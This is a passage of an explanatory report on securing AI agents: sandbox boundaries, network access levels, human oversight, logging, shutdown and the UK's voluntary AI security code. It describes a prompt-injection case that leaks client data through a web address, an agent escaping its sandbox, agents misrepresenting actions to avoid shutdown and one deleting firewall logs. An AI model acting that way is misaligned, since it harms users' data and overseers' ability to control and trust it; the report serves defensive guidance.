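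Instructions in the prompt, such as "never contact clients", can also be lost when an agent works for hours and compresses its earlier text to save space. A network rule enforced by separate software stays in place however long the agent runs. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but also tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. The Australian Signals Directorate published a similar warning on 12 November in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which is for organisations that test agents' cyber security capabilities.

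Many organisations do not limit their agents' outgoing connections. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, assessed several agents over six months and listed this as one of four recurring failures.

The model's safeguards are still necessary when an agent runs in a sandbox. A sandbox can stop the agent from contacting a stranger, but it cannot detect whether the agent has given a customer a misleading answer.

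### The five boundaries of the blast radius

An organisation has to know what an agent can access before it can limit the damage the agent could do. Heaton reports that the NCSC divides the boundary of a sandbox into five parts. The table applies them to an imaginary assistant that reads client files and looks up tax rules on the web for a small accountancy firm.

| Boundary | What it limits | What the firm should ask |
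|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | The computer that carries out the agent's commands, and what else runs there | Does the assistant share a server with the payroll system? |
| Network | The other computers that the agent can contact | Can it open any website? |
| Host machine | What the agent can do on the computer it runs on | Can it install programs or read files outside its own folder? |
| Identities | The accounts and credentials that the agent can use | Does it log in as one of the partners? |
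| Data | The information that the agent can see | Can it read every client's file, or only the one it is working on? |

A strong boundary of one kind does not make up for a missing boundary of another. AISI ran its test agents in virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) to isolate them from the rest of its infrastructure. None of the agents tried to break out or attack AISI's systems, but they didn't need to break out to reach real people because they already had open network access.

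The NCSC also wants organisations to consider what an agent can reach indirectly. If the accountancy assistant has no internet access but can send requests to an internal server that does, the internet may still be within its blast radius.

Turner describes a scale of isolation for running an agent's code, from sharing a computer with other work without any isolation to having dedicated hardware. Containers and virtual machines lie in between. A container separates a program from others on the same computer but usually shares the core of the operating system with them, so a flaw in that core may let the program escape. A virtual machine does not share that core, which generally makes it harder to escape but slower to start.

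AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* sets out an earlier scheme, divided into tools, host and network. It has no separate category for identities or data, perhaps because an agent in a test usually handles few real accounts or records. Identities and data matter much more to a business, whose agent is useful largely because it can see real files.

### The four levels of network access

The NCSC gives its most specific advice about the network. It recommends refusing all connections by default, where possible, and allowing only those the task requires. Its four levels describe how closely an organisation follows this approach.

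| Level | What the agent can contact | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything on the internet | Nothing in usefulness |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Any site that nobody thought to approve, and the time needed to maintain the list |
| 3 | Only the service that runs the model | Web research, live data and outside tools |
| 4 | Nothing, because the model runs inside the sandbox | All of the above, and any model that it cannot host itself |

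Level 3 exists because most organisations rent their models. At each step, the agent's framework sends the prompt to the model company's servers and waits for a reply, so the agent stops working if it loses that connection. At level 4 the organisation needs its own hardware, people who can run it and a model that the developer allows customers to host, which excludes many of the most capable models.

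An organisation can put different agents on different levels. An invoice agent needs the mailbox, the order database and the bank, so it would fit on level 2 with a very short approved list. A coding agent may need dozens of sites that host software components. Where an approved list is too crude, the NCSC suggests a proxy that can interpret the type of traffic and holds anything outside the agreed limits until a person approves it.

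For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers a disconnected environment the most robust choice, with the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance. AISI could have supplied some of its agents' tools this way, but it would have lost some realism, since human attackers have internet access. In its work on sandboxing, AISI had also found it hard to predict which tools a model might need. Businesses will have the same problem when they give an agent open-ended tasks, but much less with an agent that does the same job every week.

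### How a read-only agent can leak data

The accountancy assistant can't send email or change a file, but it could still leak a client's details by opening a web page. Suppose an employee asks whether a client qualifies for a tax relief. The assistant opens the client's file, which contains her income and home address, then searches the web and opens a page about the relief. The page's owner has added a line telling AI assistants to open another page and include the client's details in its web address.

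If the model follows the line, its request sends the client's income and home address to the server before any page comes back. The firm's files are unchanged, and the assistant's answer about the tax relief may be correct.

At level 1, no network control stops this request. At level 2, the firm might approve only GOV.UK and the official legislation website. The agent then could not open the malicious page. If the instruction arrived another way, such as in a document the client forwarded, the agent still could not reach the attacker's server. Heaton concludes that an approved list prevents the leak.

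That is right for a list of two government websites, but not for every list. If the firm also approves a file-sharing service where anyone can open an account, the attacker can open one too and receive the data there. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, an agent that works in a folder on the user's computer. Cowork could contact Anthropic's service, which it needs to function. An outside report showed that a malicious file in the folder could cause the agent to send the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter allowed the transfer because the destination was approved.

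Anthropic now treats approving a destination as allowing everything the agent can do there. It fixed the flaw with a proxy that forwards only requests carrying the credential issued for the user's own session.

The same problem can arise at level 3, where the agent can connect only to the model's service. An organisation at that level therefore has to check whether its agent can reach other customers' accounts on the service. The client's file still goes to the model company in the prompt, which the firm may have agreed to but the client may not expect.

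Level 4 blocks all network access. The client's details can then leave only in the assistant's answer, and the firm should still be careful about opening links in that answer on a connected computer.

Level 4 is probably excessive for an accountancy firm. The firm would have to buy hardware and use a model that may be less capable, and the stored tax rules could be out of date after the next Budget. A short list of approved sites at level 2 costs much less, but an employee who wants the assistant to read a professional body's guidance will have to wait for someone to approve the site.

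The firm could also split the work between two sessions. One would search the open web for the rules on the relief, without access to any client's file. The other would read the file and the saved search results, and could connect only to the firm's own account with the model company. A malicious line in the search results might still spoil the answer, but that session could not send the data anywhere else. However, the assistant could not adjust its search to the client's circumstances, so an employee would have to write a general question that left out the client's details.

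### Boundaries that are not really there

A network level protects an organisation only if the real configuration matches the intended one. On 7 September the AI minister told Parliament about the summer's incidents, and Narayan (2026) says in *Artificial intelligence update* that some of the test environments were misconfigured. In some cases, the operators had told the models they were in a simulation, and the models still believed this after reaching the real internet. Telling a model this can make a configuration error worse, because an agent that thinks its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back.

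Heaton describes the problem at the AI companies as "a boundary somebody assumed existed and nobody validated". The NCSC recommends validating configurations regularly. One easy check, before a launch and after every change, is for a member of staff to try to open a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the network blocks it. That would catch a missing network rule, but not a flaw like the one in Cowork, where every rule worked as written.

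A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in its coding tool. In three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project folder, because the tool processed material from the folder before asking. The tool now processes this material only after the user agrees.

Anthropic has found widely used isolation software dependable, and the part that failed was a proxy it had built itself. Older tools have been attacked and repaired for years, so an organisation without a large security team would do better to use established isolation software and test anything it adds most carefully.

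### Agents that find weaknesses in their sandbox

The NCSC also warns that an agent may find and exploit flaws in the controls around it, which could let it escape its sandbox. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to complete an assigned task. Narayan reports that in one of the summer's incidents, an agent escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

No check of the configuration would have found that vulnerability, so the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it also advises organisations to separate where the agent's code runs from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. If the accountancy assistant's code escaped from its container, the attacker would gain very little from an otherwise empty machine with another device enforcing the network rules, but would get the firm's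 passwords and logs if they were on the same server.

Extra layers help most when they do not share weaknesses. Two containers on one computer may depend on the same operating system core, where a single flaw could defeat both. Anthropic designed Cowork with this in mind. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms in its virtual machine work from outside the machine, so they should hold even if the agent takes full control of it.

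Developers also have to decide where to put the program that runs the agent's loop. AISI's toolkit keeps it outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so that everything inside starts with an explicit command. The agent could still attack the controlling program through the results it returns, a risk AISI says it is considering. Anthropic first put Cowork's whole loop inside the virtual machine, then moved it out because the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. The agent's code still runs inside, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

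Narayan told Parliament that the NCSC's recommended controls, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This is convincing for the AISI tests, because a level 2 network would have blocked most of the destinations involved. It is harder to judge for the escape through an unknown vulnerability, because prevention would have depended on another layer of defence working. Narayan also said that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so meeting general standards was not enough to prevent the incidents.

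Sandboxes will also have to keep improving. According to Narayan's summary, AISI found in its tests that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. A sandbox that was adequate at launch may not be adequate a year later. At the start of December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described these models' progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations".

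For most businesses, sandbox escapes are a smaller worry than open network access. An invoice agent has no instruction to break into anything, and an attacker who can email it has much easier options than a sandbox escape if its network is open. It makes sense to restrict network access first, then pay for stronger isolation where an agent runs its own code or handles something very valuable.

### Sandboxes that the customer cannot see

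ICAEW notes that the interim advice is also for designers and operators in small and medium organisations, but many small firms will rent a finished agent and never see its sandbox. The lettings agency in the earlier example could not check for itself whether its email assistant runs at level 1 or level 2.

Heaton turns the advice into questions for the supplier: which network level the agent runs at, whether it can have its own identity, what the supplier logs and whether the customer can see those logs. A supplier that cannot answer them is probably a bad choice, but a small firm usually cannot check the answers. A supplier might also truthfully say "level 2" when its approved list contains hundreds of services, so the firm should ask to see the list.

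Large companies considering Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software, which watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine. The isolation that contains the agent also keeps that software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Stronger isolation can therefore leave customers more dependent on the supplier's account of what happened.

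A customer usually has more control over identities and data than over the other three boundaries. Cowork's users, for instance, choose which folder the agent can see, and can make it read-only or allow changes but not deletions. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the UK law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends a strict allowlist of the tools, integrations and data that an agent may use. A small firm can often maintain such a list without access to the sandbox. The lettings agency could put its property listings in a separate folder and connect nothing else. A flaw in the supplier's network rules would then expose the listings, most of which are already on the agency's website, but not the tenants' passports.

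## Human oversight, monitoring and shutting an agent down

A small firm that rents an agent may never see the sandbox it runs in, but the firm still decides which tasks the agent gets, who checks its work and who can shut it down. The NCSC wants organisations to make these decisions before they connect an agent to real systems, starting with whether they need an agent at all.

### Deciding whether a task suits an agent

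The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider other solutions, including getting rid of a low-value process. For instance, a firm that wants an agent to chase employees for small receipts could stop asking for receipts under £10. In its May summary, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC adds that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

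Understanding is the hardest of these. The NCSC describes the workings of advanced models as notoriously difficult to interpret, and thinks an agent's tools make a particular course of action even harder to explain. A more workable reading of "understand" is that someone can establish what the agent did and whether the task called for it, because no agent built on an LLM would pass if the word meant knowing why the model chose each step.

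The low-risk rule is hard to reconcile with how organisations already use agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The conflict is smaller if "low-risk" describes the task and not the organisation, since an agent that reorders a hospital's stationery can do little harm to patients. But the insurers' agents that decide claims are not low-risk on either reading.

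The agencies also recommend controls for "high stakes" actions, probably because they expect some organisations not to follow the low-risk rule. In its August advice, the NCSC instead asks organisations to decide how much risk they will accept and to choose controls to match. The low-risk rule still makes sense as a starting point for an organisation that has never run an agent.

### The hard case of cyber defence

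Attackers are using AI to move faster, which gives security teams a good reason to want agents for sensitive work. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders cannot simply copy attackers. Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports Chismon's argument that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as a working exploit, whereas defensive work often has none. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch that takes down a company's VPN, which staff use to connect from outside the office, causes the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it.

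The article offers five factors for judging the risk of automating a defensive task. Applied to two tasks, they might work out like this:

| Factor | Summarising threat reports for an analyst | Patching the VPN |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One analyst's reading | Everyone who works remotely |
| Impact of a mistake | A missing or wrong item | Staff cannot log in |
| Criticality of the system | Low | High |
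| Predictability | Fairly high, because the output is always a summary | Lower, because the patch may clash with other software |
| Reversibility | The analyst can check the original report | Staff can restore the old version, but only after an outage |

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks. The NCSC is nevertheless planning Cyber Shield, a system that would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. The Record describes pairs of agents, with "red" ones probing systems for weaknesses and "blue" ones defending them, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists autonomous discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities "beyond human scale" among the planned functions. This work is not low-risk, and people could not assess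 every action if the agents operated at that scale.

The two positions are compatible only if people approve some kinds of action in advance. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises limiting autonomous actions to narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible ones. Blocking a known malicious website could qualify, because staff can unblock it in minutes, but patching the VPN probably could not. Chismon acknowledges that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it.

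### In, on and out of the loop

Turner reports that the NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement. Suppose a housing association has an agent that reads tenants' repair requests, books contractors, orders parts and closes finished jobs.

| Setting | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve an action before it happens | A manager approves each order for a new boiler |
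| Human on the loop | Watch the agent and step in if necessary | A supervisor sees bookings appear on a screen and can cancel them |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing, because the agent acts without human review | The agent sends tenants an automatic acknowledgement at night |

As the examples show, one agent can operate in all three settings, so it makes more sense to choose a setting for each type of action than for the agent as a whole.

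On-the-loop supervision works only if a person has time to notice a mistake and stop it before it does harm. The supervisor can cancel a plumber the agent has booked for Thursday, but cannot recall a text in which the agent has told a tenant to ignore a gas smell. The supervisor is in effect out of the loop for that message, even if the association's policy calls this on-the-loop supervision.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent acting on a hidden instruction could classify a fraudulent order as routine. The NCSC also suggests telling the agent when to stop and ask for help. This helps in situations nobody anticipated, but conventional software should enforce approval for actions the organisation already knows are dangerous.

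### When oversight counts as a control

Principle 4 of the Code covers human responsibility. DSIT recommends that Developers and/or System Operators build in capabilities for human oversight (provision 4.1) and that Developers make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for (4.2). The principle's only requirement, provision 4.3, is that where human oversight is a risk control, the organisation must "design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures" so that the oversight reduces the risk.

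4.3 applies to the housing association if its risk assessment relies on managers to catch fraudulent orders. In that case, telling managers in the staff handbook to check orders would not be enough. As a technical measure, the ordering system could refuse any order over £500 until a manager approves it. The association could test this by having the agent submit an order over £500 and confirming that it does not go through without approval. It would repeat the test whenever the ordering system changed.

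An organisation that doesn't rely on oversight has no requirement to meet under principle 4. It still has to control its risks in other ways under provision 3.1.3, and it cannot cite oversight as a reason for rating a risk as low. Provision 4.3 mainly stops organisations from claiming supervision that doesn't happen in practice.

Provision 4.2 strongly affects how useful the approval is. DSIT suggests making outputs explainable or interpretable, but an agent's explanation of its own order may be wrong, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some agents misrepresent their actions. A manager who sees only the agent's summary can check only whether it sounds reasonable, so the approval screen should show the tenant's original message, the supplier's account details and the usual price, which conventional software can fetch straight from the association's records.

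### Approval, reversal and gradual autonomy

The agencies recommend points of human control throughout an agent's work. People should be able to watch and interrupt a task, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse the results afterwards. An organisation should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility to decide which controls each one needs. The agencies give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that call for human approval.

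For moderate-stakes actions, they suggest approval by several agents, and for high-stakes ones, approval by a person as well. A second agent costs little to run and doesn't lose focus over repeated checks. However, if both agents use the same model and read the same tenant's message, a hidden instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other. The second agent is more useful if it sees only the proposed order and the association's rules, not the tenant's message.

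An organisation that can reverse an agent's actions can require advance approval for fewer of them, but some actions are less reversible than they look. The association can reopen a closed repair job in its database, for example, but the tenant may have spent a week without heating. It can make other actions reversible by adding a delay, such as holding outgoing letters for an hour or keeping deleted records in an archive for 30 days. Under provision 5.3.1, System Operators should also be able to restore a known good state, which would help if the agent had changed thousands of records before anyone noticed.

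The agencies recommend extending an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. For example, Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments in office hours and moving to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The housing association might let the agent book plumbers for a month before letting it order boilers.

However, a good record on easy work is limited evidence. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each booking, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 bookings without one. Its record on bookings is also weak evidence of how it would handle orders. The process should restart, at least in part, when the agent gets a new model. Provision 11.2 recommends that Developers treat major updates as new versions and test their security again.

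### Agents that act faster than people can review

Critics of human oversight point out that an agent can finish a task before anyone has read its first step. The NCSC accepts that agents may act faster than people can meaningfully review. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, gives the example of an agent that compares products, accepts the terms and pays almost simultaneously, so the user struggles to follow.

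An agent's speed is a serious problem for a person on the loop, but matters much less for a person in the loop, because the software waits for their answer. The main difficulty for a person in the loop is the number of requests. If the repairs agent asks for approval 400 times a day and each check takes a minute, checking takes six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of one employee's working day. If fixed rules let through the nine in ten requests that fall within agreed prices and use approved contractors, the remaining 40 take 40 minutes.

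Organisations can also limit how much an agent does in a given time and automatically restrict its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest. For example, the association could have software pause the agent if it cancels more than ten bookings in an hour, while people set the threshold and investigate each pause. This catches sudden changes much better than slow attacks, such as one that cancels three bookings a day.

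AI can also do some of the monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how, after its agents compromised Hugging Face, OpenAI set up an AI system to monitor the reasoning its models write as they work. Such a system can read far more than a person can, but it can also make mistakes or be fooled. The agencies therefore recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

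### People who approve by habit

The other common objection is that people stop paying attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists "oversight fatigue" and overreliance on AI among the risks of using AI in security work. It also advises buyers to ask suppliers how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for a coding agent's requests, which fits this concern but doesn't prove it. At that rate, a manager handling the association's 400 daily requests would refuse 28. Those refusals might show excellent judgement if they were the 28 bad requests, or be nearly worthless if the manager picked them at random. The approval rate doesn't show how often people notice when an agent is wrong, which is what an organisation needs to know.

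The housing association can measure how often managers approve bad requests by planting some. Suppose it adds 20 orders a month with a wrong bank account or an absurd price, set up so that approving one has no effect. If managers approve 12 of them, they are missing more than half of fairly obvious errors. The association should then add stricter limits instead of reminding managers to concentrate. Knowing that some requests are tests may also keep managers more alert.

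Human review worked in one of the summer's incidents, when a volunteer maintainer refused malicious code from an AISI test agent. ICAEW reports that, in AISI's account, human review was critical to limiting the damage, and human vigilance mattered more than technical barriers with more capable agents. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one case. The maintainer was judging a stranger's code, had the expertise to spot the problem and lost nothing by refusing. A manager clicking through requests from the employer's own software while tenants wait has none of these advantages.

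Approval is therefore most useful for a small number of decisions that the reviewer understands and has time to refuse. It should come on top of limits on permissions and payments, which work equally well when the reviewer is tired. The agencies also advise giving priority to reviewing cases where a person refused an action. A refusal may be the first sign of an attack, and reviewers who see that their refusals are followed up have more reason to keep checking.

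### What to log

If an agent does get something wrong, the organisation needs records to find out what happened. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to analyse these records both in near real time and afterwards. They come from several places:

| Record | What it contains | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The prompts, tool results and text that the model produced | Whether the model's account of its actions was true |
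| Tool calls | Which tool the agent used, with what details | What the tool then did on its supplier's servers |
| Access logs | Which accounts and files the agent opened | Why it opened them |
| Proxy and network records | Which outside computers the agent contacted, and when | What it sent, if the traffic is encrypted and the proxy cannot read it |

Comparing these records reveals more than reading any one of them. Suppose that, according to the transcript, the repairs agent closed 40 duplicate jobs, but the database log shows that the jobs came from 40 different tenants. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend automatic checks for such gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its observed behaviour. These checks depend on each agent having its own identity.

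The NCSC advises making logs immutable where possible, so that investigators can trust them. To stop an agent from deleting evidence, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs, the agencies recommend running agents in enclaves without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. An organisation can also send each record to a separate system that allows new entries but not changes to existing ones. This guarantees that nobody has edited the transcript, but the transcript can still contain false statements by the agent. The best way to check those statements is to compare them with records made by other equipment, such as the proxy.

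Provision 12.1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities. An agent's tool calls are clearly system actions, but DSIT does not mention transcripts, so an operator could meet the wording without keeping them. Provision 12.2 only recommends that System Operators analyse their logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, so an operator that keeps logs but never analyses them can still meet the Code's monitoring requirements. The NCSC's interim advice goes further and recommends real-time monitoring for higher-risk uses.

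Agents produce so many records that staff will want to have another AI model read them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that this carries its own risk of prompt injection. If a tenant's message contains a hidden instruction, the reviewing model will read it in the transcript too. That model should therefore have no tools except one for raising an alert. Transcripts will also contain tenants' addresses and health problems, so the association has to restrict who can read them.

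The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents easy for outsiders to identify. An agent's internet address can point back to its owner, and its messages can state who runs it. If the repairs agent started sending a contractor hundreds of messages at night, the contractor would know who to call, perhaps before the association noticed the problem.

### Shutting an agent down

The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt its agents immediately. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, quotes the security expert Daniel Card's view that anyone monitoring a misbehaving AI can turn the power off. That may be true of one agent on one machine, but Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

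Turner reports that the NCSC also expects organisations to be able to restrict network access rapidly and interrupt communication between agents and the model. For the repairs agent, a full shutdown might involve these steps:

1. Stop the program that runs the agent's loop, and switch off whatever starts it. If each incoming email launches the agent, it will otherwise be back within minutes.
2. Cut off access to the model, for example by cancelling the key that the association uses for the model company's service. The agent cannot choose another step without the model, and neither can any sub-agent using the same key.
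3. Block the sandbox's network connections. A script that the agent wrote earlier may still be running, and it doesn't need the model.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials, including logged-in sessions and any access that it passed to other services.
5. Cancel actions that are waiting to happen, such as scheduled payments and letters.
6. Keep the logs and a copy of the agent's memory for investigators.

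Cutting off the model is the quickest way to stop many agents at once if they all depend on the same outside service. If the model runs inside the sandbox, as at the NCSC's strictest network level, the association has to stop the machine itself. A customer who rents a finished agent may control only its credentials, in which case the best emergency measure is to withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox and the ordering system.

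An agent should not be able to access the controls used to oversee, monitor and shut it down. The agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and a hijacked agent with administrator access could restore its own credentials.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. If the repairs agent is stopped after cancelling one heating engineer but before booking another, a tenant may be left without heating. The association needs a list of unfinished jobs, and staff who can take them over by phone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing how work continues when AI tools fail, though its advice is about cyber defence.

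According to Axios, OpenAI aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown works at any hour without waiting for a manager, but it will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. An attacker who learned what triggers it could also use it to halt the service. For a repairs agent, a false alarm delays work by a few hours, so the association can use a sensitive trigger. A hospital or power company would have to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm a runaway agent could do.

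No provision in the Code explicitly requires organisations to be able to stop a running AI system. The closest is provision 6.5, which covers tested incident and recovery plans. The association could meet it with a drill in which someone reports a fault at an inconvenient time and staff measure the time until the agent's last connection closes.

### Who is accountable

The NCSC says that people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, the access it receives, the safeguards around it and the consequences of what it does. It wants organisations to be clear about who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The interim advice also calls for named individuals or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity.

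The NCSC adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". If the association judges its night supervisor by the number of repairs closed, stopping the agent will lower that number. A supervisor who needs a director's permission to stop it may also wait too long.

The NCSC's list also helps to prevent an organisation from putting all the blame on whoever clicked "approve". If a manager who has to check 400 requests a day approves a fraudulent order, the manager has made a mistake. Whoever assigned that workload to one person is also accountable, because that decision concerns the safeguards around the agent.

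This is organisational advice and doesn't determine who is legally liable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. In a six-person firm, the owner can hold all five of the NCSC's roles, as long as someone else knows how to stop the agent when the owner is on holiday.

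## How a voluntary code is meant to be taken up

No law on AI security obliges a housing association to name the people who can stop its repairs agent. DSIT's Code is much less demanding than the NCSC on this point, and its requirements apply only to organisations that adopt it. But according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), anyone who seeks to adhere to the Code should meet at least every "shall" provision, so an organisation can't claim to follow the Code if it meets only some of them.

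A contract can make the same provisions binding. If the association's agreement with a software vendor requires the vendor to meet EN 304 223, a vendor that ignores a "shall" provision breaches the contract, and the association may be able to claim damages or end the agreement. Regulators can also use the guidance indirectly. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office could treat a departure from a published baseline as a sign that an organisation's security was inadequate.

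The government's plan relies mostly on the first of these routes. It wants customers, foreign standards bodies and trusted advisers to ask for the Code often enough that suppliers find it easier to comply.

### The 2024 consultation

DSIT proposed a voluntary code and a global standard as a single package, and invited views on it from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Many came from trade and membership bodies answering for many companies. Of the 72 organisations that gave a headquarters location, 54% were based in the UK and 26% in North America.

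Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the overall approach, 80% agreed with it, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Support for the 12 principles in the draft ranged from 83% for supply chains to 90% for staff awareness. DSIT added the thirteenth principle, on disposal, after the consultation.

These figures are good evidence that respondents wanted a code and a standard, but weaker evidence that they opposed a law. The question did not ask people to choose between voluntary and binding rules, and some respondents wanted DSIT to make the requirements mandatory later. About 13 of the 116 were opposed, some because they thought a new standard was unnecessary and others because they wanted binding requirements immediately. A later question was more relevant because it asked about DSIT's analysis of the alternatives, which included regulation. Of the 98 people who answered, 64%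 agreed and 20% did not, and those who explained their disagreement often called for mandatory requirements.

DSIT justified not legislating by citing support for its proposal, its wish to build international agreement on baseline requirements first, and its own analysis, which had found that regulation would be burdensome, particularly for smaller companies. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing the requirements, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security, and that companies offering AI services could use the Code to stand out from competitors.

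DSIT presented this as its priority "for now", and the Code was still voluntary in early December 2026. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the measures announced in October include changes to legislation.

### A standard that other countries can adopt

A software company that sells in many countries is unlikely to redesign its product for one country's voluntary code. It might do so for an international standard, because the same work would satisfy customers in several markets. DSIT chose ETSI to write that standard because industry has a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast.

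The NCSC wanted minimum requirements that the security community would support for their clarity and the AI industry would accept as proportionate. Its slide deck *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* also explains that officials went beyond a technical specification because they hoped a European Standard would fit with the EU's AI Act. They planned to promote the standard inside and outside the EU.

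National standards organisations voted to approve EN 304 223. Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* describes this approval as strengthening the standard's authority across global markets. Estonia made the ETSI text a national standard from 31 December 2025, and Slovenia completed its adoption the following week. Neither adoption creates a legal duty to follow the standard. The Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation alongside it, so compliance is voluntary there, as it is in the UK.

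EN 304 223 also has a potential rival in *prEN 18282*, a draft standard on cyber security for AI systems from a joint group of CEN and CENELEC, the other two official European standards organisations. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The catalogue links it to the EU's AI Act but marks it as not harmonised. Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard can generally presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If prEN 18282 gains that status, companies selling high-risk AI systems in the EU will have a stronger reason to follow it than EN 304 223.

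DSIT promised to update the Code to match the ETSI version. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that it expected this soon after January 2026, but DSIT does not appear to have published a revision. The two texts number their provisions differently, so a buyer who refers to either in a contract should give its title and version.

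### Buyers who ask their suppliers

Provision 2.7 extends the Code along the supply chain through due diligence. It requires an organisation to check an external provider, but only recommends that the provider pass the check. An organisation could find that its provider ignores the Code, record this and still sign the contract.

Related provisions are also worded as recommendations. Where an outside company is responsible for some of the AI security risks, System Operators should obtain assurance that the company can address them (3.3). Contracts with cloud companies should support compliance with the Code's infrastructure requirements (6.6).

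A few demanding customers can have a wide effect. Most vendors sell roughly the same product to everyone, so if one large hospital insists that an agent have its own identity, the vendor will probably build that feature for every customer. The vendor may then question the companies that supply its model and tools. AI Standards Hub, a UK body that helps organisations use AI standards, expects EN 304 223 to give buyers a common baseline for supplier requirements and to make audit evidence easier to produce. One shared list of requirements would also be less work for a small vendor than a different list from each customer.

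The chain is weakest where the supplier is much larger than the customer. A lettings agency with six staff can't make a leading model company fill in a form. Sotiropoulos's Implementation Guide allows for this. A small organisation can ask its providers to complete a simple self-assessment checklist. If a provider has no specific evidence of compliance, the organisation can review the provider's documentation and write down what it finds.

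Public bodies have more bargaining power because they buy so much. If a government department required EN 304 223 in a tender for an agent that handles correspondence, every bidder would have to consider it. Some respondents to the consultation asked the government to promote the Code in this way. DSIT replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement, among other areas, to keep the work aligned. This is much weaker than a rule that departments must buy only from suppliers who comply.

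### Related codes, insurers and advisers

DSIT publishes several codes of practice that organisations can combine. The AI Code supplements the software code, and there is also a Cyber Governance Code for directors. The governance code could help the AI Code spread, because boards decide what to spend on security. When it announced the AI Code, the government warned that boards often struggle to engage with cyber issues because they lack understanding, training or time (UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*). A director who has learned to ask about cyber risk may go on to ask who approved a new AI agent's access to the payment system. However, some respondents to the consultation were already confused by the number of codes.

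DSIT's *Cyber security codes of practice* also covers Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and protection against malware. A buyer can ask for the certificate, which makes the scheme much easier to use than a code without one. The controls also help protect agents, since an attacker who can log in as an administrator doesn't need prompt injection. But a certified firm could still run an agent that acts on instructions hidden in an email.

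Insurers could create another incentive by asking about agents before they offer cyber cover, and by charging more or excluding some losses if the answers are poor. This is a possibility rather than an established policy, and insurers would find it as hard as buyers do to check what they are told.

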